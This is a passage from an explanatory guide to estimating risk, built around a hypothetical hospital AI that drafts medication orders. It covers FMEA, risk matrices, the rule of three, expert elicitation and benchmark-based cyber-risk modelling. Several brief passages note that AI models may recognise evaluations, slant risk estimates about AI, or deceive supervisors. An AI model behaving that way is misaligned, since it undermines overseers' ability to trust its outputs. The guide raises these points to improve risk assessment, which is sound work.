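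Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, asked four language models to suggest failures that both teams had missed. They got 190 suggestions and kept 79 that were new and made sense. The experts' scores for these averaged only 36, but three exceeded 125, the second team's threshold for high risk. All three concerned responsibility. The highest, at 360, was that staff skip the quality checks because they assume the software has done them. The other two were that staff leave the checking to a colleague and that nobody is assigned to check the contours. Nair and colleagues concluded that training should concentrate on who must check what. Two groups of users in South Africa replied that their own rules already settle this, though they agreed that people could become complacent.

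FMEA was useful here for finding problems and starting arguments about them, but its numbers are harder to use. A fall in the mean score from 91 to 68 doesn't imply a quarter fewer injuries, because each score is the product of three ratings and has no unit. In the third study, failing to understand the training material and mixing up versions of a plan both scored 72. The experts rated the first 9 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 1 for detectability, and the second 6, 2 and 6. The South African users thought the training problem was a low risk in their clinics, but raised the wrong plan as a practical concern.

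The scores also depend on who gives them. The language models gave the same 79 failures a mean score of 110, three times the experts' mean, mostly because they rated severity and detectability higher. Those models are now out of date, but human teams differ too. In a study presented at ESTRO (2026), a European radiotherapy congress, Lucas, Gilmore and colleagues had two centres separately assess their own AI contouring software. One centre listed 11 risks and the other 18, with only five in common. Teams also disagree on what counts as a high score. Two of the studies that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed used the same scale, but one set the cut-off at 75 and the other at 300.

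De Kerf, Barragán-Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, tried to get round such differences. Eight European centres scored an imaginary process in which software does nearly everything and people review the plan at the end. The researchers divided each centre's ranks by that centre's own highest ranks, so that a strict centre wouldn't dominate. The final human review was the riskiest step, averaging 0.46, just ahead of automatic contouring at 0.44. The centres varied so much that the order of those two means little, but the software that passes work from one step to the next scored only 0.07. A hospital can use these scores to decide where to look first, but not to estimate how many patients will come to harm, and De Kerf and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment ruled out an estimate of absolute risk.

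The high score for human review shows that FMEA is also limited by scoring one failure at a time. A failed review causes harm only if there is an error for it to miss. The clinician's and pharmacist's checks in the hospital are barriers, so the relevant rate is how often they fail on orders that are already wrong. Separate scores for the model's errors and the failed checks don't give that rate.

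The car industry has moved away from multiplying the ranks. In 2019 its American and German trade bodies introduced a look-up table called action priority, which gives severity the most weight and detectability the least. Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, tried both methods on 63 possible failures that nine physicists had scored. The traditional method selected 30 for action, including all 7 that the table selected. It selected more because it takes the top quarter of the risk priority numbers and adds every failure with a severity of 8 or more.

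Rangel and colleagues found the table easier to use and less affected by disagreement among the physicists. The second claim is doubtful, because the table flagged 8 failures with average scores and 38 with the highest score that any physicist gave, while the traditional method's count rose only from 24 to 30. The table would also do little for the hospital, because its extra weight on severity can't separate pathways that all lead to the same harm.

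### Splitting the likelihood in two

An annex to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, divides the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the chance of a hazardous situation, in which somebody is exposed to a hazard. P2 is the chance that this situation leads to harm. Multiplying them gives the probability of harm. If a drug pump delivers too much in 20 of every million uses, and one such overdose in 10 injures the patient, there will be 2 injuries per million uses.

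The split is useful because engineers can estimate how often a pump delivers too much, and doctors can estimate how often that injures someone. It also helps people avoid comparing figures that measure different things. The hospital's assessors count wrong doses, which is only P1 in the standard's terms, so their figure will look worse than that of a manufacturer who counts injuries.

Software makes P1 hard to estimate. A programming mistake causes the same failure whenever certain conditions occur, and developers who understood the mistake well enough to estimate how often that happens would usually fix it. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, therefore tells developers to assume that the software will fail (a probability of 1) when they decide how strict their development process must be. Related guidance, IEC/TR 80002-1, recommends the same worst-case assumption when nobody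 can estimate the chance of a software fault. The other events in the sequence keep their own probabilities, so the assessment focuses on how bad the harm would be and what could prevent the fault from harming the patient.

Setting the probability to 1 is sensible for the software link in Pathway C. The assessors can suppose that the link will one day alter an order, and ask whether the pharmacist would notice. But they shouldn't use the 1 to compare Pathway C with the other pathways, because as a frequency it would mean that the link alters every order, and Pathway C would seem far more likely than any other on the list.

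The assumption suits machine learning less well. A model makes errors on ordinary inputs, so testers can count them. Temple and Rowbottom, in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, counted gross failures in a system that outlines organs in the head and neck and found them extremely rare. Replacing such a count with a likelihood of 1 would discard good evidence, because a model that errs in 1 order in 10,000 would look no better than one that errs in 1 in 10.

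But a measured error rate applies to one version of a model and one group of patients. In *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring system* (2026), the overlap between automatic and reference outlines was 0.88 for the first version of a system and 0.93 for the second, where 1 would be perfect. Another update could make the results worse, and a change in either direction would make the old figure out of date. The hospital should use a measured rate for Pathway A if the test orders resemble its own, and measure again after each update. The worst-case assumption is still useful for failures that ordinary tests can't sample, such as those an attacker causes deliberately.

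### Bands and what they hide

Wisakanto and colleagues use probability bands because they think an exact probability for an unprecedented event would be falsely precise. Their highest likelihood level, LL-8, runs from a 1 in 10 chance to certainty. Each level below it, down to LL-1, is ten times less likely, so LL-4 covers 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and LL-1 stops at a lower limit of 1 in 100 million. The lowest level, LL-0, is for events rarer than 1 in a trillion, such as building a perpetual motion machine. The scale therefore has no level for events between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

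There are also six levels of severity, from at least one death to at least 500 million, with equivalents in money and other kinds of damage. A table gives each combination of likelihood and severity a risk level from 0 to 9. An event at LL-4 gets a 2 if it would kill at least 20 people and a 6 if it would kill at least 3.5 million.

The likelihood levels apply to the whole period of the assessment, such as a year. Suppose a fault has a chance of 50 in a million on each taxi trip. A fleet that makes 100,000 trips a year would average five such faults a year, and the chance of at least one is above 99%, which is LL-8. Using the chance per trip would wrongly put the fault at LL-4.

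Grouping likelihoods into bands hides differences within a band and exaggerates differences across its edges. If one band runs from 10 to 100 per million, pathways at 11 and 90 per million get the same score, although one is about eight times as likely as the other. Pathways at 9 and 11 per million get different scores, although hardly anyone could tell them apart. A safeguard that cut a pathway's likelihood from 90 to 11 per million would prevent 88% of its harm without changing its score, while one that cut it from 11 to 9 would prevent 18% and lower the score by a level. If managers reward teams for lowering their scores, teams will choose more safeguards of the second kind.

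Bands are most misleading when assessors apply them to single steps. Suppose a pathway has four steps, each with a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The likelihood of the whole pathway could then be anywhere from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000. It is better to estimate each step as a number and put only the likelihood of the whole pathway into a band.

The final risk levels lose still more detail. At the lowest severity, a 2% chance and a 90% chance both get a 4. The levels can also rank a risk with fewer expected deaths above one with more. A 2% chance of killing one person (0.02 expected deaths) gets a 4, while a 0.9 in a million chance of killing 3 million people (2.7 expected deaths) gets a 3.

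### The case against risk matrices

A table that combines likelihood and severity in this way is a *risk matrix*. Most have coloured cells, with red for the worst risks, green for the mildest and yellow in between. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined how well they can work in principle. Cox assumed that each hazard has a true frequency and a true severity, and that its risk is the product of the two. Cox then required every hazard in a red cell to be a greater risk than every hazard in a green one. Even this modest requirement means that a red cell can never share an edge with a green one.

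Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, mostly because very different risks fall in the same cell or in cells of the same colour. In some circumstances, a matrix does worse than chance.

In Cox's example, frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and values above 0.5 count as "high". The matrix rates a hazard as low risk if neither is high and medium if one is. Suppose that severe hazards are rarer, so that the two numbers always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 has a risk of 0.14, the product of the two, and the matrix rates it low. One with a frequency of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 has a risk of only 0.035, but the matrix rates it medium. In fact, every medium hazard has a lower risk than every low one. A medium hazard has one number above 0.5 and the other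 below 0.25, so its risk is below 0.125, while a low hazard's risk is at least 0.125. When comparing a medium hazard with a low one, the matrix is therefore always wrong about which is riskier, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

The example is artificial, but more severe hazards are often rarer. People who use matrices mostly don't dispute the mathematics. Julian Talbot, a risk consultant, replied in *What's Right with Risk Matrices?* that a matrix is a practical way to display and discuss judgements, and that people shouldn't expect it to replace a calculation. A matrix also takes little effort to make, and a busy committee can read it at a glance. This is a fair defence of using a matrix to present risks. It fails when an organisation has a rule of funding red risks and making yellow ones wait, because people are then using the colours to decide, not just to inform a discussion.

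If every step on both axes stands for a factor of ten, an assessor can compare hazards by adding each one's two ranks. A hazard whose total is at least two higher than another's is certain to be the greater risk. If the totals are closer than that, the assessor needs actual numbers.

The hospital avoids the worst of Cox's problem because it is assessing a single harm and so uses only one column of the matrix. Within a column, two pathways with different likelihoods can get the same rating, but the less likely one can't be rated higher. The problem would return if the assessors drew a grid with the model's error rate on one axis and the rate of missed errors on the other, since those two rates also have to be multiplied.

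### A rule for choosing

Before picking a scale, assessors should write down their decision and the result that would change it. They can then use the coarsest scale that would show that result. If confirming a patient's weight takes almost no time or money and the hospital will do it anyway, a word such as "likely" is enough. If the hospital has twenty pathways and time to study five, bands will usually separate those worth studying from the rest. If it must choose between a more accurate model and a check on the software link, it needs frequencies per order, because it must compare how many wrong doses each would prevent. If a regulator sets a limit of 10 per million, a band that ends at 10 is precise enough for a pathway near 1 but not for one near 9.

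When assessors feel too unsure to give a single number, a wide range expresses that doubt better than a word or rank. "Between 5 and 500 per million" conveys more uncertainty than "unlikely", and other people can still use it in a calculation or show that it was wrong. If the hospital's board prefers colours, the assessors can add them to the final page and keep the numbers in the file.

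## Estimating how likely each pathway is

The hospital's assessors have chosen to record likelihoods as frequencies per order. They can estimate these by counting how often each step in a pathway happens, because the separate steps are much more common than seriously wrong doses that reach patients. Such doses should be rare, and the assessors would learn little from two or three cases a year about which pathway to worry about. Even if staff catch nearly every wrong draft, each one they catch helps the assessors estimate how often the model errs.

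For the clinician's check in Pathway A, the assessors want the share of wrong drafts that clinicians miss. The best evidence for a figure like this is a count from real use, followed by experiments, then benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), then expert judgement. Most assessments have to use the weaker kinds of evidence for at least some steps.

### Counts from use

A count of failures is strong evidence if the assessors also know how many times the failure could have happened. For Pathway C, the hospital can compare each order the clinician signed with the order the pharmacy received. Suppose it does this for 200,000 orders (an invented number) and finds that the software link altered none of them.

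The link may still alter some orders. If it alters a share *p* of orders at random, the chance that *n* orders all arrive intact is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The assessors can set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*, which gives a value very close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". With no alterations in 200,000 orders, the 95% upper bound on *p* is 3/200,000, or 15 per million.

The rule also shows how much evidence a claim of safety needs. To lower the bound to 1 per million, the hospital would need 3 million orders with no alterations. A single altered order among the 200,000 would raise the bound from 15 to about 24 per million.

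The 15 is an upper bound, not a best guess, so the assessors should compare it with upper bounds for the other pathways. If they compare it with best guesses, Pathway C will look more likely than the evidence suggests, simply because nobody has tested the link for long enough.

The calculation assumes that future orders will resemble past ones, which is doubtful for software. A fault in the link might affect only one rarely used drug. If 40 of the 200,000 orders were for that drug, the upper bound for that drug alone is about 7%. Counts also leave out failures that nobody noticed. Suppose passengers in the driverless taxis report 5 missed pedestrians in 20,000 trips. Engineers then watch the video from 500 random trips and find another 5. At that rate, there were about 200 missed pedestrians in all, forty times as many as passengers reported.

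### Why incident databases seldom give rates

Incident databases record many failures but usually don't record how often the systems were used. If a database has 20 reports about medical chatbots one year and 40 the next, the chatbots may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may have used them, or journalists may have become more interested in them.

MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* notes that reports to the AI Incident Database are voluntary and vary in detail, and that some sampling bias is inevitable. That bias makes it risky to use an incident database to divide a known total between pathways.

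Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, add that it is hard to tell how much AI contributed to an incident. Public lists of software vulnerabilities usually don't record AI's part in finding or exploiting a flaw, even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of the damage from a single event also differ widely. As attackers use AI more routinely, researchers will find it harder to establish how often attacks would have succeeded without it.

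Incident reports are still good evidence of causes. One well-documented overdose can prove that a pathway exists and show which checks failed. To estimate a rate from such reports, the hospital needs its own records of both errors and orders.

### Experiments and red-team tests

An experiment can measure a step that seldom happens naturally. By putting dummy errors into draft orders, the hospital can learn what fraction of errors clinicians miss, without waiting for the model to make enough mistakes. The hospital needs to remove every dummy order before the pharmacy acts on it.

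Such a test leaves out errors that its designers didn't think of, and people may behave differently because they expect a test. The hospital can check for this by comparing how often staff catch dummy errors with how often they catch real errors that a later audit finds. If they do much better on the dummies, the test overstates how often they catch real errors. Similarly, participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that AI models may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

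In a red-team test, people try to make a system misbehave or get past its protections. One success proves that an attack is possible, but many failures don't give a reliable estimate of how often attacks will succeed. The rule of three doesn't apply, because attackers' attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, and once one finds a method that works, others can copy it. The success rate can then rise from almost zero to almost 100% within a day.

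An uplift study compares how well people do a task when some have access to an AI model and others don't. This comes closer to measuring how much AI adds to a risk than testing the model alone. But nobody can run a realistic study of a state's best hackers attacking defence sites. Results also apply only to the model tested. For this reason, and because of the cost, Murray and colleagues chose not to base their estimates on red-team tests or uplift studies.

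### Benchmarks

Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks instead. These are easy to run on every new model, and the tasks stay the same, so an estimate tied to a particular score can still be used when a better model appears. But a benchmark measures only what a model can do on its tasks, not who will use the model, what they want or what defences they will meet.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) looked at two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Most of the others used multiple-choice questions or had a language model mark the answers. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws to find, exploit or repair. Neither tests whether a model can trick an employee into giving away a password. The researchers still had to use them to inform estimates for phishing, which consists mostly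 of such trickery.

Assessors can also find a gap between benchmark scores and harm in later data. If a risk model predicts that AI at some benchmark score will increase damage tenfold, and AI systems reach that score without any visible change in yearly losses, the assessors should reconsider how they linked the score to damage. They can't conclude much from a month or two of data, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool.

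### Asking experts

When there are no good measurements, assessors have to rely on expert judgement. An expert's estimate reflects what that person believes, and may leave out anything they have never seen. Jackson and colleagues regard the heavy use of expert judgement in AI risk modelling as partly a way to make up for weak evaluations. They also point out that experts need some data to reason from, so tests are still needed.

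*Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting estimates from experts and combining them. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes how to run one version, IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first research the questions and answer them privately. Next, they see everyone's answers under code names and discuss the differences with a facilitator. They then answer privately again, and the organisers average the second answers. The discussion is meant to expose misunderstandings and share evidence, and experts don't have to agree.

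For each quantity, the experts answer four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How sure are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The order of the questions matters because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. For the probability of a single event, the procedure omits the fourth question, since few people can say how confident they are in their degree of belief.

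Experts will give ranges with different levels of confidence, so the organisers stretch or shrink the ranges to a common level, often 80%. Suppose an expert's best guess is that a taxi's camera would miss 25 of every 1,000 pedestrians in dark clothes, and the expert is 60% confident that the true number is between 10 and 70. The organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which moves the lower end from 10 to 5 and the upper end from 70 to 85. Hemming and colleagues cite research in which letting experts choose their own confidence and then adjusting the ranges reduced overconfidence.

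Their example concerns the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the remaining expert's guess raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Most of the improvement came from correcting one extreme answer, and taking the median in the first round would have had much the same effect.

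Discussion doesn't always change minds. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament in which participants estimated the chance of global catastrophes and could earn money by persuading each other, but few changed their views. Experts can quickly clear up a misunderstanding about units, but they may still disagree about how the world works after months of argument.

The way the organisers average the answers can also hide disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert puts a rate between 1 and 3 per million and another puts it between 97 and 103. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 49 to 53, a narrow range that neither expert believes. Averaging their probability distributions keeps both possibilities, a rate near 2 and a rate near 100. Hemming and colleagues recommend averaging the ends because it is simple, but acknowledge that this method performed poorly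 in an analysis of 73 elicitation studies. When experts disagree this much, the hospital should keep both possibilities.

The simplest average gives every expert equal weight. Reputation is a poor reason to give some experts more, because age, experience and publications are bad guides to who will estimate well. Past performance on similar questions is a better guide. In Cooke's classical model, the best-known way to weight experts by performance, the organisers include test questions whose answers they know but the experts don't. They score each expert on whether the true answers fall within the expert's ranges about as often as the expert's stated probabilities imply, and on how narrow those ranges are. Experts who do well on both get more weight, and those who do badly on the first may get none.

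The hospital could draw its test questions from last year's pharmacy audits, such as how many orders in a thousand had the wrong units. It would need a good number of them, because with only a few it would partly be rewarding luck. Even an expert whose 80% ranges contain the true answer 80% of the time in the long run will capture it in 6 or fewer of 10 questions about one time in eight.

### From benchmark scores to an estimate of harm

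Murray and colleagues' method combines most of these kinds of evidence in six steps. One scenario they later modelled illustrates the method. In it, a criminal group of moderate skill breaks into a small company through a flaw in its internet-facing software, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

After choosing this scenario, the researchers divide it into four parameters: how many such groups there are, how many attacks each group attempts per year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year. They further divide the chance of success into a chain of smaller steps, which they take from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

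Third, they estimate each parameter for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. They use police figures, security companies' reports and past cases, and an expert reviews the estimates. To test whether reviewers were paying attention, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they gave to one reviewer, along with the reasoning for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and they accept that seeing a finished model may still bias a reviewer's own estimates towards those in the model.

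The fourth step is to choose an indicator, here a benchmark, for each parameter and rank its tasks by difficulty. In the fifth, experts use the IDEA procedure to estimate how much AI would change the parameter. They answer questions of this form: if this is the hardest task that a model can solve more than nine times in ten, and the criminals have full access to the model, how likely are they to succeed at this step? The experts' answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty form a curve that links benchmark performance to the parameter. For the ransomware scenario, each expert made 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revised them. To save time, the researchers didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

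The last step is to combine the experts' answers. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from the range that expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, and the results form a distribution of expected yearly damage. Each draw uses only one expert's values, so the results reflect any tendency for experts who are pessimistic about one parameter to be pessimistic about the others. It is harder to account for how the steps in a pathway depend on one another, which the next section covers.

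This procedure is better than multiplying best guesses because experts usually give the most likely value, not the average. Suppose the number of groups is between 2 and 20, and most likely 5. The method estimates the average as (2 + 4 × 5 + 20)/6 = 7, which is 40% higher than the best guess. If all four parameters were this lopsided, multiplying the best guesses would give only about a quarter of the expected damage.

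### What the method found for cyberattacks

In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. They compared the world without AI to two levels of AI capability. The first level matched the best public scores in October 2025, when models had solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical model that could solve everything in both. Nine of the 43 human experts the researchers approached made estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

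At the October 2025 level, AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. A model that could solve both benchmarks increased the risk further. In some scenarios AI mostly increased the number of attackers, while in others it raised their chance of success or the damage they did. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor to the increase.

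To divide the increase in risk among the parameters, the researchers compared them on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. If AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples their chance of success, total risk rises eightfold. Quadrupling is the same as doubling twice, so the chance of success accounts for two thirds of the increase on this scale.

For state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage was lower when attackers used AI. Claude explained this by saying that the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. That may be right, but the method caused part of the drop. The estimates without AI had wide, lopsided ranges, which raised their averages. Claude's estimates with AI had narrower, more even ranges, so the average could fall even when the best guess barely changed. Assessors who find that a new hazard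 makes a system safer should check whether a similar change in the ranges explains the result before accepting it.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some of that difference is unavoidable, since a probability can't exceed 1 but a number of attackers has no obvious limit. Disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they took the others' views seriously. On a scale where 1 means they always did and 0 means there was no connection, experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the figure without AI.

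Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the comparisons may help to set priorities. Even the comparisons need care, because the study assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve, so it doesn't measure what a developer's existing safeguards already prevent. It also averages over good and bad years, and the experts may not have allowed enough for a rare attack that does enormous damage.

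AI has advanced a long way since October 2025. Scores were already rising fast before then, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. Jackson and colleagues (2026) report that models increasingly score too well on benchmarks for the results to distinguish them. They welcome tests closer to real attacks, such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks. The study's hypothetical model is therefore probably a better guide now than its "state of the art". The curves relating benchmark scores to risk allow this update, but only if the experts were right about capabilities they had not yet seen.

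### Language models as estimators

Language models can provide estimates faster and more cheaply than human experts. The cyber study compared the two by having both human experts and Claude estimate the ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply when the estimates are combined. For example, estimates that are 70% lower for the number of groups, their attempts and the damage would together give a total about 37 times lower. In the study, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's.

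Claude's five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. This agreement is little reason to trust the estimates more, because one model playing five experts is much closer to one expert than to five. Claude sometimes estimated a smaller effect for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said that this AI could solve all the easier tasks too.

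Newer models forecast much better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on the institute's own benchmark. In September the institute launched a dashboard of risk forecasts by four leading models. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Human experts who had answered a similar question a few months earlier estimated 0.3% and 2%.

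The models on the dashboard therefore give higher risk estimates than the human experts, while Claude gave lower estimates than the humans in the cyber study. The questions and the models were different, but assessors can't assume that language models always err in one direction and correct for it. Success on a forecasting benchmark also doesn't establish how well the models can estimate the chance of a catastrophe in 2050, because a benchmark can only score forecasts whose outcomes people already know.

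Jackson and colleagues also object that AI would be estimating the risk of AI. Models with similar designs and training data may share blind spots with the system they assess. A more capable model might also infer what its estimates are for and slant them. How much this matters depends on the step being estimated. There is little special reason to distrust a language model's estimate of how often a software link corrupts an order, but its estimate of how often a model from the same family would deceive its supervisors is much more suspect.

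The hospital could reasonably use language models to make a first estimate for every step and to find arguments its experts have overlooked. It should include models from different developers and give them the same test questions it gives people. For the few steps that could change its decision, it should still ask people who know the hospital. Jackson and colleagues point out that officials may also be less willing to accept a machine's estimate, even if it is just as accurate as a person's.

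### Forecasts of a whole risk

The dashboard's headline figure covers every way in which AI might cause a catastrophe, and some large surveys of human experts are nearly as broad. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 areas of risk. They gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Some of the areas are broad, such as "false or misleading information" and one that combines cyberattacks with weapons development. The ratings can help a government decide which areas to study, but they can't be used to identify the most likely pathway within an area or where a safeguard would break it.

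The survey's figures are far higher than the 0.3% that experts gave the Forecasting Research Institute for 2030, but the two aren't directly comparable because they define the harm differently. The survey counts any of three outcomes as a catastrophe: more than $100 billion in damage, more than a million deaths, or the collapse of democratic norms. The institute's question requires hundreds of millions of deaths. Anyone who borrows such a figure for an assessment should first check which harm it covers.

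Forecasts of a whole risk are more useful when they include a condition. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3% per year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. This fivefold increase is a good reason to watch for those abilities, but it doesn't show whether AI would add most to the risk by bringing in more attackers, helping them make a virus or helping them spread it.

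### How far professional teams disagree

Engineers have estimated the risks of chemical plants for decades, so they might be expected to agree. Between 1998 and 2001 a European project called ASSURANCE tested this by having seven experienced teams assess the same ammonia storage site. The teams shared the same documents, could visit the plant and agreed on some common assumptions. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, compared the results. Six of the teams estimated frequencies for a common list of accidents, including these:

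| Accident | Lowest estimate (per million years) | Highest estimate (per million years) | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unloading arm breaks or comes off a truck | 0.15 | 3,700 | 25,000 |
| 10-inch pipe ruptures | 0.02 | 400 | 20,000 |
| Unloading arm breaks or comes off a ship | 4.1 | 5,800 | 1,400 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 4-inch pipe breaks | 59 | 730 | 12 |

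For the truck's unloading arm, one team expected an accident about every 270 years and another about every 7 million years.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in what the teams counted. For one pipeline, a team counted 10 metres of pipe while others counted nearly a kilometre. For the 10-inch pipe, one team counted only the 20 hours a year it expected the pipe to be in use, while others counted the whole year. Some teams assumed 10 truck deliveries a year and others 20. The teams also used different databases of equipment failures, and in a few cases took different numbers from the same source.

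The six teams agreed much more closely on how to rank the accidents. Four ranked a failure of the ship's unloading arm as the most likely, and all six ranked a burst truck tank as the least likely. This agreement helps somewhat if the aim is only to decide where to look first. But people agree most easily about the top and bottom of a list, and a hospital choosing between two safeguards of similar cost is probably comparing pathways in the middle.

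The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident would need, instead of estimating frequencies, and reached nearly the opposite order. It ranked the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's unloading arm among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that the number of barriers means little without a judgement of how good each one is. The same applies to an AI developer who reports that a model has four layers of protection without saying how often each one fails.

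In an earlier European exercise on the reliability of engineered systems, the teams' own error ranges were much narrower than the differences between the teams' estimates. A single team's range therefore probably understates the uncertainty, even when the team has worked carefully.

The hospital can find out how much this matters by asking two small groups to estimate the same steps separately. When their figures differ, they should first check whether they counted the same thing. One group may count a wrong draft even if the clinician discards it and asks the model to redo it, while the other counts only the final version. Agreeing on a definition settles that kind of difference. If the groups still disagree, the assessors should make the range for the step at least wide enough to include both estimates.

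## Combining steps and pathways into a total

Once the hospital's assessors have estimated the likelihood of every step, they multiply the estimates within each pathway to get that pathway's likelihood, then add the results to get the likelihood of the harm. Most mistakes come from treating steps as unrelated when the same factor makes several of them more likely.

### Multiplying and adding

For a pathway with *n* steps,

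*P*(pathway) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Each *p* after the first is the probability of that step when all the earlier ones have happened. The hospital's numbers, which are invented, give:

| Pathway | First error | Clinician misses it | Pharmacist misses it | Wrong doses per million orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the model errs | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| B: the record is wrong | 2 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 |
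| C: the link alters the order | 1 in 100,000 | Comes too early to help | 0.3 | 3 |
| Unlisted remainder | | | | 7 |
| Total | | | | 35 |

The three named pathways add up to 28, and the remainder brings the total to 35. Model errors are five times as common as wrong records, but wrong records cause four times as many wrong doses because both checks are weak at catching them.

Adding is exact here because the assessors filed every wrong dose under one pathway only. If a single case could follow two pathways at once, they would have to subtract the overlap:

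*P*(A or B) = *P*(A) + *P*(B) − *P*(A and B)

For rare pathways the overlap hardly matters. If A and B were independent, both would happen on about one order in 10 billion. For common ones it does matter. Suppose a taxi fleet has a 30% chance of a camera collision in some month and a 20% chance of a map collision. If these are independent, the chance of at least one collision is 30% + 20% − 6% = 44%. With more than two independent pathways, it is easier to work out the chance that none of them happens and subtract that from 1:

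*P*(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂) … (1 − *P*ₖ)

Over a longer period, the safest method is to add the expected numbers of wrong doses, which is always valid, and convert only the total to a probability. The hospital should expect 3.5 wrong doses in 100,000 orders, so the chance of at least one is about 97% if one wrong dose doesn't make another more likely.

The formula for independent pathways gives too high a total when the pathways share a step. Suppose hackers have a 1 in 10 chance of getting into a network, and then two ways to copy the data out, each of which works half the time. Each complete pathway has a likelihood of 0.05, and the formula gives 0.0975 for the two together, even though both need the same break-in. Murray and colleagues calculate the shared step once, multiplying the 0.1 chance of breaking in by the 0.75 chance that at least one way of copying the data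 works, which gives 0.075. They also allow for attackers who must commit to one route, for example because trying it might expose them. The total is then 0.05.

### When one cause weakens several barriers

The calculation for Pathway A is right only if 0.05 is the chance that the pharmacist misses an error that the clinician has already missed. Suppose the assessors got the 0.05 by testing pharmacists separately, on a random sample of wrong orders. They then find that one shift in ten is overloaded, and that both checks are much worse on those shifts:

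| | Overloaded shifts (10%) | Other shifts (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician misses the error | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Pharmacist misses the error | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Both miss it | 0.176 | 0.001 | 0.0185 |

Each check has the same average miss rate as before. But both checks miss an error 0.0185 of the time, instead of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so Pathway A causes 18.5 wrong doses per million orders rather than 5, and the total rises from 35 to 48.5. If the overloaded shifts handle a tenth of the orders, about 95% of Pathway A's wrong doses now happen on those shifts, so a hospital that tested its checks only on ordinary days would miss nearly all of the problem.

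Pathway B doesn't need the same correction. Its 0.2 is already conditional on the clinician's miss, because the assessors estimated it from orders that the clinician had wrongly approved. Raising it for overloaded shifts would count the overload twice.

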